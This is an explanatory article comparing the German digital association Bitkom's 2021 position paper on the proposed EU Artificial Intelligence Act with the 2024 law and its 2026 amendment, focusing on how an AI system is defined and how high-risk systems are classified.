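# Bitkom's 2021 position paper on the proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act, compared with the law adopted in 2024

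## Bitkom, the 2021 proposal and the August 2021 paper

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted an amended version in 2024 and changed it again in 2026. The law bans a few AI practices, places strict conditions on a larger group of "high-risk" systems and leaves most AI alone. A company that sells software in the EU has to work out whether its program is an AI system, whether that system is high-risk and, if so, how to show that it complies.

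Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2021), commented on the Commission's draft in a four-page position paper dated 4 August 2021, *Bitkom principles for the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. Bitkom accepted the basic design but asked for a narrower definition of AI, a clearer test for high risk, and technical standards early enough for companies to use them.

### Who Bitkom is

Bitkom is short for the German name of the Federal Association for Information Technology, Telecommunications and New Media. The association dates from 1999, according to its *About us* page. In its first transparency report, Bitkom (2025) counted 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024, including more than 1,300 medium-sized firms, about 750 startups and nearly all the global technology companies. Of the members, 82.7 per cent had their headquarters in Germany, 8.1 per cent elsewhere in Europe and 6.3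 per cent in the United States. The proportions were similar a year before the August 2021 paper, when Bitkom put the German share at 80 per cent and the American share at 8 per cent.

Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. Formally, every full member has one vote in the general assembly, whatever its size or fees, and staff of the member companies work out positions in more than 100 committees. The four vice-presidents whom Bitkom listed in 2025 came from Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica Deutschland, Accenture and the software firm GFT. A position on AI thus has to suit companies that develop AI systems, resell them or only use them, which may be one reason why so much of the August 2021 paper is general.

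Bitkom has an entry in the EU Transparency Register (number 5351830264-31), where Parliament and the Commission disclose lobbying in Brussels, and another in the German federal lobby register. For 2025 it reported lobbying expenses of between €5.15 million and €5.16 million and the equivalent of 24.32 full-time posts, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the full printout of the German entry. These figures cover 222 legislative projects, from 6G networks to the digitisation of the courts. They do not show what Bitkom spent on the AI Act in 2021, before it first registered in Germany in February 2022. One of the listed projects is the German law that implements the Act, on which Bitkom sent a 12-page statement to the Chancellery and three ministries in March 2024.

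### The position of 2020

Bitkom had started from a much more hostile position. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document with its first ideas for regulation, and on 12 June 2020 Bitkom replied with 25 pages of comments. It wrote that Europe did not, in principle, need a law specific to AI. Bitkom argued that existing law applied whatever the technology, and that where gaps appeared, the authorities for health, transport or finance knew their fields better than the makers of a horizontal law (one that covers all sectors) could. It rejected AI-specific product-safety legislation and an AI-specific liability regime.

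The Commission argued that a lack of trust was keeping companies and citizens from using AI. Bitkom replied that the Commission had no empirical basis for this, and that expected costs and legal uncertainty were more likely causes. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small firms. Bitkom also wanted the Commission to compare the risks of each use of AI with the risks of not using it, a comparison it found missing from the White Paper's discussion of recruitment software.

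The 2020 comments also include a fallback position. If a law had to come, Bitkom wrote, companies needed to be able to tell easily whether an application was AI and, if so, whether it was high-risk. The White Paper had suggested a cumulative test, under which a system would be high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risk. Bitkom called this test potentially reasonable, but warned that a list of high-risk sectors would be very hard to manage and said the Commission should drop the sector element if it could find no clear criteria. By August 2021 Bitkom no longer had these reservations and wanted the test in the law.

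The Commission did not accept the main argument and chose a horizontal law. In the explanatory memorandum to its draft (*Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021, in German), it reported that participants in the White Paper consultation had largely favoured regulatory action.

### What the Commission proposed

COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 proposal) was a draft regulation. Regulations apply directly in every member state, without national laws to transpose them (Library of Congress, 2021).

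The Commission sorted AI into four levels of risk. It wanted to ban the practices at the highest level, and its press release gave as examples social scoring by governments and toys with voice assistants that encourage children to do dangerous things. Companies could sell or use high-risk AI systems, the second level, only under strict requirements. The third level carried only transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else was minimal risk, and the Commission did not intervene there. The excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* place the vast majority of AI systems at this level, including spam filters and AI-enabled video games.

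Nearly all of Bitkom's paper concerns the high-risk level. The proposal classed AI systems as high-risk in two ways, the first of which was based on product safety law. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product such as a machine, a toy or a medical device, or was itself such a product, and if EU law already required an outside body to check that product. Most of these product laws follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model in which a law sets general requirements and technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission planned to have the AI requirements checked within the procedures those laws already prescribed. Cars and aircraft fall under an older type of product law. The 2021 proposal would not have applied to them directly, but the Commission would have had to take the proposal's requirements into account when writing later rules for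 those sectors.

Under the second route, a system was high-risk if it was intended for a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit or assessing evidence in a criminal case, even if it was software that was not part of a physical product.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The provider had to manage risks, govern its training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, it also had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the requirements. In some cases the provider carried out the assessment itself, and in others an outside "notified body" did. The company that used the system professionally, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal and the "deployer" in the 2024 Act, had lighter duties.

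The 2021 proposal relied heavily on three annexes, whose numbering can mislead anyone reading papers from 2021 today. Annex I, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed the programming methods that made software an AI system: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. The legislators later deleted this list and moved the list of product laws to Annex I.

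| Annex | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| I | List of techniques | List of product laws |
| II | List of product laws | Criminal offences for which police may use live biometric identification to find suspects |
| III | List of uses | List of uses, revised |

When Bitkom asked in 2021 for deletions from "Annex I", it meant the list of techniques. In a paper from 2025, "Annex I" refers to machinery and medical devices. Some article numbers also changed. Harmonised standards are still in Article 40 and common specifications in Article 41, but the regulatory sandboxes (test environments under an authority's supervision) that Bitkom cited as Article 53 are now in Article 57. Article 53 now deals with general-purpose AI models.

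### From the proposal to the law in force

Before the end of 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) circulated a compromise text in which its presidency had rewritten all of Article 6, which covers high-risk classification, and updated the list of uses. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. As their negotiations entered the last phase, Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, jointly called on both institutions to uphold the risk-based approach. The two institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the 2024 Act).

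Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (here "the 2026 amendment"), changed the 2024 law and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It may therefore meet demands from Bitkom that the original law did not.

### The August 2021 paper as a document

The paper is in English and has no named author. The letterhead lists two contacts: Lukas Klingholz, then Bitkom's head of cloud and AI, and David Adams, its manager for EU public affairs. The paper is dated two days before the Commission's consultation on the proposal closed on 6 August 2021, though Bitkom does not mention the consultation. The text shows signs of haste, such as words run together and a recommendation to use "existing and existing standards".

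Bitkom set out its demands in three groups. The first concerned scope. Bitkom wanted two entries struck from the list of techniques, the cumulative test written into the law, a legal definition of "significant risks", and a central role for sandboxes. The second concerned harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. Bitkom approved of them but pointed out that the ones the draft relied on did not yet exist, and it wanted the Commission to write its own substitute rules only in exceptional cases. The third concerned institutions. Bitkom wanted enough capacity in the bodies that check and supervise AI systems, a clearer fit with existing product law, and a European AI Board that would keep practice uniform across member states with the help of outside experts.

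In the August 2021 paper, Bitkom no longer opposed the law, although a reader of its 2020 comments might expect it to. It welcomed "the Commission proposal's risk-based approach" in the first sentence and the link to the New Legislative Framework a few lines later. It described the use of AI in high-risk areas as socially and economically desirable, but feared that overlapping and partly vague requirements would hold that use back.

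Bitkom criticised how the list of high-risk uses works, saying that in many cases a company cannot tell whether its application is high-risk. The paper does not object to any particular entry or say what should be on the list, and the words "Annex III" do not appear in it. In 2020 Bitkom had been more specific, questioning the treatment of recruitment software and remote biometric identification.

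Bitkom wrote in the introduction that extending product-safety law to AI inside products made sense, but that the limits of this method for "stand-alone and foundational AI-systems" needed more thought. This remark has aged better than the rest. It was written more than a year before ChatGPT, and the 2024 Act does contain separate rules for general-purpose models. However, Bitkom proposed no alternative that could be compared with the Act.

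The paper offers similarly little evidence throughout. Bitkom warned of a "compliance burden" but gave no figure for it, and objected that the definition would cover "a very large number of software applications" but named none. A sceptical official would have wanted examples at these points. Bitkom supplied more detail in further papers in January and February 2022, and the examples in them make it possible to test what its general complaints meant in practice.

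### Comparing the demands with the law

The comparison is based on wording. A demand counts as met if the law contains the rule Bitkom asked for, in its words or in others with the same effect. It counts as partly met if the legislators moved from the 2021 proposal towards Bitkom's position but stopped short, or dealt with the same problem by different and weaker means. It counts as not met if the text stayed the same or moved the other way. Some requests concern conduct, such as the request that the Commission order standards before the law was published, and these are judged by dates. Others are too vague to be judged unmet, such as the request for "clear and easy-to-handle requirements", which hardly anyone in Brussels would have opposed. Provisions that Bitkom welcomed in the draft and that remained in the law do not count as concessions.

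A match between Bitkom's demands and the law is weak evidence that Bitkom influenced it, because other associations made similar demands in the same months. They included ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry; DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce; and BVDW, which represents the digital economy. DOT Europe, a Brussels association of internet companies, and the European AI Forum, a network of national AI associations, published similar papers. Even if the legislators did listen to industry, the text alone is not enough to tell which group they listened to. Some of the ideas also came from outside the industry, such as the cumulative test, which Bitkom says it took from the Commission's White Paper.

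Timing is just as poor a guide to Bitkom's influence. Within months of Bitkom's complaint that the high-risk class was unclear, the Council presidency rewrote Article 6, in the Council's words, "to clarify the logic behind the classification". Bitkom may have persuaded someone, but it is equally plausible that national officials found the article difficult on their own.

Spending figures do not show whether Bitkom influenced the AI Act. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), a news report on a study by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Those totals cover the whole industry and every digital law it lobbied on. Crediting Bitkom with a clause of the Act would require evidence closer to the drafting,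 such as an amendment that copies its language or a record of a meeting followed by a change to the text. Comparing Bitkom's demands with the final wording cannot rule out its influence either, because an association can also succeed by keeping something out of a law, which the comparison would miss.

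## Deciding whether a program is an AI system

Most companies need to read the rest of the Act only if their program counts as an AI system. In August 2021 Bitkom called the Commission's definition "extremely broad" because of its list of techniques.

### Why the list reached ordinary software

Under the 2021 proposal, an AI system had to be software developed with at least one technique on the proposal's list, and it had to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that served objectives set by people and influenced its surroundings. Only the list could exclude many programs. A payroll program, for example, meets the other conditions because it is software, people set its objective, and its output determines how much employees are paid.

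The list covered machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, and two other groups. The logic- and knowledge-based group included knowledge bases, "inference and deductive engines" and expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down. The statistical group contained "statistical approaches", Bayesian estimation (updating an estimate as new data arrive), and search and optimisation methods. No entry required a minimum level of complexity. Taking an average is a statistical approach, and a program that draws a conclusion from two if-then rules is arguably a deductive engine.

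Bitkom asked to delete only "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches" from the list. This was an odd choice, because expert systems, knowledge bases, Bayesian estimation and optimisation would have stayed, and much of the software that worried Bitkom also fits under those entries.

### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, circulated new wording on 29 November 2021 that kept the list but also required the system to infer how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". Bitkom (2022) welcomed this in its detailed comments of 4 January and built on the Slovenian text instead of repeating its call for deletions. It was also considering a reference to autonomy, borrowed from the OECD's definition, because it saw the potential for harm where a system acts autonomously, but it had not yet put this into its proposed wording.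 Bitkom added in a footnote that people need not set the objectives, since one AI system can produce goals for another. The 2024 Act reflects both the idea of autonomy and the point about objectives.

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a working paper of the Council of the EU, contains the Council's next major version, from 2022, with Germany's remarks. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, the Council had added that a system that uses rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically is not AI. However, both terms that Bitkom wanted to delete had moved to the recitals, where statistical techniques were listed as examples of machine learning, and inference and deductive engines as examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

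Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a position paper for the final negotiations, compares the later versions of the definition. In December 2022 the Council deleted the list of techniques, required "elements of autonomy" and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Parliament's June 2023 text was close to the OECD's and mentioned neither techniques nor inference. It covered any machine-based system with some autonomy that generated outputs influencing its environment. Read literally, that could include a thermostat. Bitkom nevertheless understood both versions as narrower than the Commission's and particularly liked the emphasis on machine learning in Parliament's recitals.

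In the same paper Bitkom asked the legislators to concentrate on "methods that learn from data" and to define AI systems as "non-rule based". This would have removed the whole logic-based group, a much larger change than the two deletions of 2021. It was also hard to reconcile with Bitkom's wish to align the Act with the OECD's definition, which was not limited to learning.

### Article 3(1) of the 2024 Act

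The final definition has no list and closely follows the wording that the OECD adopted in November 2023. The Commission divides it into seven elements.

| Element | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Runs on hardware and software | No software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Produces an output without a person controlling every step | Fully manual systems |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Can learn and change while in use | Nothing, because it is optional |
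| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded, or that emerge from data or behaviour | Almost nothing |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | Most conventional software |
| Type of output | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence on "physical or virtual environments" | Has an effect on objects, data or digital spaces | Purely passive systems |

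The ability to infer therefore largely replaces the 2021 list as the test for whether a program is an AI system. Under Recital 12, a system can infer because it has learned from data or because it reasons from knowledge that people encoded in it. The recital also keeps Slovenia's phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" and the Council's exclusion of software that merely executes rules that people defined.

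These last two points are hard to reconcile, because people write the rules of an expert system too. The difference must lie in how the program uses them. A diagnostic expert system combines many encoded facts to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that patient, while a simple program carries out the instruction written for each case. A lot of software falls between these two. In January 2024, Germany's AI association, the KI Bundesverband (2024), still criticized the definition, though it asked whether the collapse of the Act might do more damage.

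### The Commission's guidelines

The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days earlier, Bitkom had complained that many systems were hard to classify and that the European Commission was only then about to publish urgently needed guidance. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) appeared on 6 February.

In the guidelines the European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as a reference mainly to the way developers build a system. It then describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition, even though some of them can infer in a narrow sense:

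- systems that improve or speed up established mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or displaying sales figures
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

The guidance on rule-based software is less helpful. The Commission still names inference and deductive engines as AI techniques, and gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. Later in the same document, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart. The law firm Linklaters similarly complained in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that it is unclear what "logic-based" means when all computer programs use logic.

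The Commission adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission has promised to update them where practice requires it, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still refer readers to the July 2025 text. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, appears to have left the definition of an AI system unchanged. Its recitals explain a new definition of "safety component" and new definitions for smaller companies, which matter at later stages.

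### Three programs under both definitions

Bitkom's *The AI Act*, dated 14 February 2022, lists 15 products that its members feared would count as high-risk AI. For three of them, the main doubt is whether they are AI at all.

**A Kalman filter.** Sensors in a car are noisy, and a Kalman filter combines each new reading with a prediction from the previous ones. In the simplest case the calculation is

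new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

where K is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the prediction becomes less certain relative to the sensor. If the filter predicts 50 km/h, the sensor reads 53 and K is one third, the new estimate is 51.

Under the 2021 proposal, a Kalman filter in a car was an AI system. It is software, engineers set its objective, and its estimate influences what the car does. Bitkom classed the technique under "statistical approaches". Deleting that entry from the proposal's list of techniques would probably not have excluded the filter, because it is also a textbook case of Bayesian estimation, which the proposal listed too.

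Under the 2024 Act, the filter meets the autonomy element because it calculates estimates without anyone controlling each one. But it probably does not meet the inference element, and so is not an AI system, because engineers fixed its equations in advance, including the one that updates K, and it does not derive a model of its own. Statisticians would still call the calculation inference. If a developer used machine learning to tune the filter's settings, the Commission's exclusion could still apply, because it covers learned parameters that feed into established physical models. The Commission's guidelines do not mention Kalman filters.

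Rule-based gear-shifting software changes gear according to fixed rules that experts wrote, such as shifting up above a certain engine speed. Bitkom classed it as an expert system, which would have made it AI under the 2021 proposal. That is a broad reading of the term, because a few shift rules are much simpler than a diagnostic program with a store of medical knowledge. But the proposal's list set no threshold, so a cautious manufacturer could not have ruled out that the software was AI. Bitkom's two proposed deletions would have left "expert systems" on the list.

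The 2024 Act gives a much clearer answer. The gearbox software acts on its own and has physical effects, but it only executes rules defined by people, so recital 12 excludes it from the definition of an AI system. It would count as one if the manufacturer trained it on driving data to work out when to shift.

Radiology report software takes the findings a radiologist records after examining an image and puts them into the right fields of a report. Bitkom classed this as a logic-based approach, a category it had not asked to delete. On that reading, the program was an AI system under the 2021 proposal because it produced content for a purpose that people had set.

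Under the 2024 Act, a program that copies a doctor's findings into a template does only basic data processing. It does not learn or draw conclusions, so it is not an AI system. But Bitkom's description also mentions "free-text reporting", and a product that uses a language model to write that text would be an AI system, as would one that finds the abnormalities itself. Two products sold under the same description could therefore be classified differently. Citeline's *EU Clarifies AI System Definition, Including Specific Medical Technologies*, a trade-press report, also found that medical technology does not automatically fall inside or outside the definition.

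### Should the definition be narrow?

The most consequential open case is logistic regression, which Bitkom did not include among its examples. Logistic regression is a formula that turns facts about a person, such as income and missed payments, into a probability, such as the probability of defaulting on a loan. A computer finds the weights in the formula by fitting it to past cases. That looks like learning from data, and the Council's version of December 2022 named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. But the Commission's guidelines mention it in the passage that excludes systems for mathematical optimisation.

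Data Protection Report's legal analysis *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says that many systems for credit scoring and insurance underwriting would escape the Act if the exclusion covers logistic regression in general. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that the passage concerns only software that makes calculations more efficient and that the Act still covers a regression used to make decisions about people. ICCL also criticizes the Commission's suggestion that long use is a sign of basic data processing, because a method's age has nothing to do with whether it infers.

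ICCL has the better argument on the wording of the Act. Recital 12 treats deriving a model from data as inference, and the legislators put credit scoring on the list of uses, so they can hardly have meant to exempt one of the standard ways of doing it. However, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports that practitioners and regulators are still uncertain.

A wider argument for a broad definition is that harm depends on what a program decides. A family that wrongly loses a benefit is harmed just as much whether the program used five fixed rules or a neural network. A narrow definition also gives companies and authorities a reason to choose techniques that keep them outside the law. CAIDP Europe, a civil-society group, proposed a definition based on what a system produces, with no requirement that it infer anything.

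Bitkom's reply starts from the Commission's own reasons for regulating AI: opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. Software with fixed, known rules has few of these traits, and Bitkom wanted the Act to cover only systems whose risks differ from those of conventional software. This argument is convincing for software that controls a gearbox, because engineers can inspect and test its rules. It is much less convincing for software that decides benefit claims, because the rules may be simple but applicants may never see them. A definition based on technique cannot distinguish between these two cases.

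The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so the burden of a broad definition is also easy to overstate. The definition matters most for products such as medical devices. Many of these already need a third-party assessment for reasons unrelated to AI, so the definition may be all that keeps their ordinary software out of the high-risk class.

### The two deletions

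Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025) proposes many changes to the law but has no heading on the definition of an AI system.

The 2024 law omits "statistical approaches", as Bitkom requested, so using statistics no longer makes a program AI unless the program also infers. Bitkom's request was met even if the law still covers some logistic regression. Bitkom never asked to remove machine learning from the proposal's list of AI techniques, so a regression that learns from data could have counted as AI even after the deletion.

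The legislators only partly met Bitkom's request to delete "inference and deductive engines" from the list. They excluded simple rule-based software, which was Bitkom's practical concern. But they kept systems that reason from encoded knowledge, and they made inference the main test of whether a program is AI.

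## Deciding whether an AI system is high-risk

The Act imposes few duties relating to an AI system unless the system is high-risk. In every version of the law, Article 6 sets the rules for deciding this.

### Article 6 in the 2021 proposal

The product route covered regulated products and their safety components where the product law required a third-party assessment. The term "safety component" was broad and included both parts with a safety function and any part whose failure would endanger people or property.

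A single sentence in the proposed Act made every use listed in Annex III high-risk. The annex grouped these uses into eight areas, such as employment and critical infrastructure. A provider could argue that its system served an unlisted purpose, but not that it served a listed purpose harmlessly. Software that removed duplicate job applications arguably counted as recruitment software, and therefore as high-risk, just as much as software that rejected applicants.

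### Bitkom's alternative

Bitkom wanted the law to use the White Paper's cumulative test, under which a system in a risky sector was high-risk only if its use was also likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment software would not normally have counted as high-risk, because although health care is a risky sector, a flaw in the software is unlikely to create significant risks.

The August 2021 paper leaves out the White Paper's exceptions to this test. Under the White Paper, AI used for recruitment, in situations affecting workers' rights, or for remote biometric identification would always have been high-risk. Two of Bitkom's later examples concern the allocation of work, so the test it asked for might not have exempted them.

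Bitkom also asked for a clear definition of "significant risks" in Article 3, and for a way to assess each system in its context and application. It proposed no wording for either until 4 January 2022, when it redrafted Article 6. Under the redraft, a system on the list of uses would be high-risk only if it posed "a risk of harm to the health and safety" or a risk to fundamental rights. For products, Bitkom added the condition that the relevant product law must itself class the product as high-risk "or an equivalent thereof".

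Bitkom's redraft was weaker than the demand behind it because it omitted the word "significant". Bitkom took the new criterion from Article 7 of the 2021 proposal, which covered additions to the high-risk list, but left out the requirement that the risk be at least as great as that of systems already listed. Without such a threshold, almost any system with some chance of doing harm poses "a risk", so on a literal reading the new criterion would have exempted very few systems.

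### From "purely accessory" to Article 6(3)

The Council's version of December 2022 made an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision or action and therefore unlikely to pose a significant risk. The Commission would have had a year after the law entered into force to specify what that meant.

In June 2023 Parliament chose a more direct criterion, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authority, which would have three months to object. The provider could be fined for misclassifying the system.

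In its paper for the final negotiations, Bitkom supported both changes but preferred Parliament's, which it said "answers one of Bitkom's first demands". It rejected the notification procedure because a wait of at least three months would delay products and would not fit how software teams work. Bitkom wanted to keep notification as a voluntary option for unclear cases.

The 2024 Act combines the two approaches. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption applies when the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates them in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

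| The system is intended to | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a finished promotion report | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| detect decision patterns or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging completed benefit checks that depart from earlier practice | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
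| perform a preparatory task | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the individual case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even when it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their work performance, finances or reliability. Many of the listed uses are forms of profiling, so the exemption is of little use for software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants. It is more useful for tools that do supporting tasks, such as translation and document filing.

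Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish the registration requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it in the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or the member states where they sell the system. They must still name the condition they rely on, and authorities can request the full assessment.

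### What counts as a significant risk

In January 2022 Bitkom proposed defining risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Article 3(2) of the 2024 Act has the same wording as Bitkom's proposal, apart from an added "an". Bitkom's wording was already in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, word for word. International safety standards have long used the same formula, and in 2023 Bitkom itself attributed the definition to the New Legislative Framework. Both texts follow older product-safety language, so the match is not evidence that anyone copied from Bitkom.

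The definition of risk in Article 3(2) also sets no threshold for when a risk is significant. A one-in-a-million chance of death and a one-in-ten chance of a minor inconvenience both combine probability and severity, but the definition gives no way to tell which is significant. Parliament's 2023 text defined "significant risk" as a risk that is significant because of its severity, intensity, probability, duration and reach. That definition listed relevant factors but was circular, and the final Act does not define the term.

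The four conditions have largely replaced a separate test of significant risk. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system poses such a risk. A system that meets at least one condition can therefore be exempt even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none is high-risk even if it could do little harm. Treating such low-harm systems as high-risk is hard to reconcile with what Bitkom wanted. The Commission's reading is plausible because the Act ties the exemption to the conditions, but a company could argue before the Court of Justice that this reading leaves the opening words about significant risk with no function of their own.

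The Commission also reads the conditions for exemption narrowly. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to exempt a system, nor is splitting it into several modules if their joint output shapes the decision. Some of the Commission's examples are more generous. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the official checks the relevant information. But a summary can leave out a decisive finding, and it is of little use if the official has to reread every report to check for omissions.

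The Act required these guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. It then extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, these will not be binding.

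### The product route and "safety component"

Bitkom wanted the classification to follow each sector's own risk classes, but the 2024 Act did not adopt this approach. It kept third-party assessment as the decisive condition, which Bitkom had called too formalistic. Bitkom's best example was medical devices, where three of the four classes need an outside assessment although only class III poses the highest risk. The legislators knew about this mismatch, since a recital of the Act explains that an AI system can be high-risk under the Act while the product is only medium-risk under the medical device rules.

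Bitkom's January 2022 redraft left it unclear when a safety component in a toy or lift would be high-risk. Toy and lift safety laws do not sort products into low-risk and high-risk classes, so such a component could have been high-risk only if an authority found some "equivalent" in those laws. Bitkom did not say what an equivalent might be.

In 2026 the EU's legislators narrowed the product route in a different way, having concluded that the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation, quality control or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify. Third-party assessments also do not count towards high-risk status if a product needs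 them only for other reasons, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety.

However, a system still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes the same qualification. For example, an AI feature that controls a lift's doors would be a safety component, but one that only shortens waiting times would not. The change also does not affect AI systems that are themselves regulated products, such as diagnostic software. Most of Bitkom's medical examples were of this kind.

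### Four of Bitkom's examples

In February 2022 Bitkom listed seven systems it expected to be high-risk under the list of uses. Four of them illustrate the practical effect of the changes since then.

The 2021 proposal classed any AI used for "task allocation" among workers as high-risk. This would have included call centre software that sends a call from a German number to an agent who speaks German. Bitkom objected that such a tool posed none of the risks the law was meant to address.

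Point 4(b) of the list now covers only the allocation of tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". In 2023 Bitkom still worried that language skills might count as a personal trait. The European Commission distinguishes traits or social identity from neutral job requirements, such as a forklift permit. A recorded language skill that the call requires looks more like the permit, so this system is probably not high-risk. The answer changes if the software guesses the language from an agent's name, because the Commission does not accept criteria that stand in for nationality or ethnicity. It also changes if the software prefers agents with good customer ratings.

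**Assigning routes to truck drivers** was high-risk under the 2021 proposal for the same reason. Bitkom argued that people were more likely to plan routes unfairly because the mathematics of logistics is too complex for them, but it offered no evidence.

Under the 2024 wording, a planner that uses only location, availability and the required licence is outside the list of high-risk uses. The Commission says that assigning work by distance to a delivery should generally not be high-risk. If the planner gives the better routes to drivers who are punctual or rarely refuse a job, it allocates work by behaviour and is high-risk. The exemption in Article 6(3) would not apply, because rating drivers in this way is profiling. A planner that also changes drivers' regular working hours could be high-risk for another reason, since point 4(b) covers decisions on the terms of employment.

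An online shop may use a model to estimate whether a customer will pay, and remove the option to pay by invoice if the risk is too high. Bitkom classed this as an evaluation of creditworthiness, which both the 2021 proposal and the 2024 law list as high-risk. It questioned that label because the seller bears most of the loss, while the customer only has to choose a less convenient way to pay.

This argument has had little effect on the law. The model evaluates a person's finances or reliability, so it profiles the customer and does not qualify for the exemption, however small the harm. The shop's model could still avoid being classed as high-risk in two other ways. The 2024 Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but the European Commission requires fraud detection to be the main purpose. The Commission also limits the entry to essential services, which excludes leisure loans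 and premium credit cards, among others. But it counts loans and payment services with a small amount of credit attached as essential, and buying on invoice is close to these. Most such models are probably still high-risk.

A power network operator can use machine learning to identify equipment that is likely to fail, then use the results to decide what to replace first. The 2021 proposal listed safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Bitkom accepted that this kind of system had a safety function but questioned whether it was high-risk.

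The entry on electricity remains, so the outcome depends on the 2026 definition of a safety component. The tool serves efficiency if the provider sells it solely to help spend a replacement budget well, but it has a safety function if it is sold to prevent fires or other accidents. Bitkom's description fits both, because the tool also singles out equipment whose failure would have the worst consequences. Even a tool sold for efficiency would be a safety component if its errors endangered people, for instance because the operator had stopped inspecting equipment that the model rated as sound. Article 6(3) would probably not exempt the tool. It does not profile anyone, but ranking equipment for replacement is more than a procedural or preparatory task.

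The legislators also added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance to the list, and removed police use of AI to detect deepfakes. They did not adopt Parliament's proposed entry for the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms, which Bitkom had opposed as a duplication of the Digital Services Act. The Commission can now remove uses from the list as well as add them, and it can amend the conditions in Article 6(3).

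### Who decides

In September 2023 more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called on legislators to drop the exemption and return to the Commission's automatic rule. They objected that the exemption let providers decide whether the strictest duties applied to them, despite their financial interest in the answer. A careful company would bear the full costs of compliance, while a less scrupulous competitor could avoid them by declaring its system harmless.

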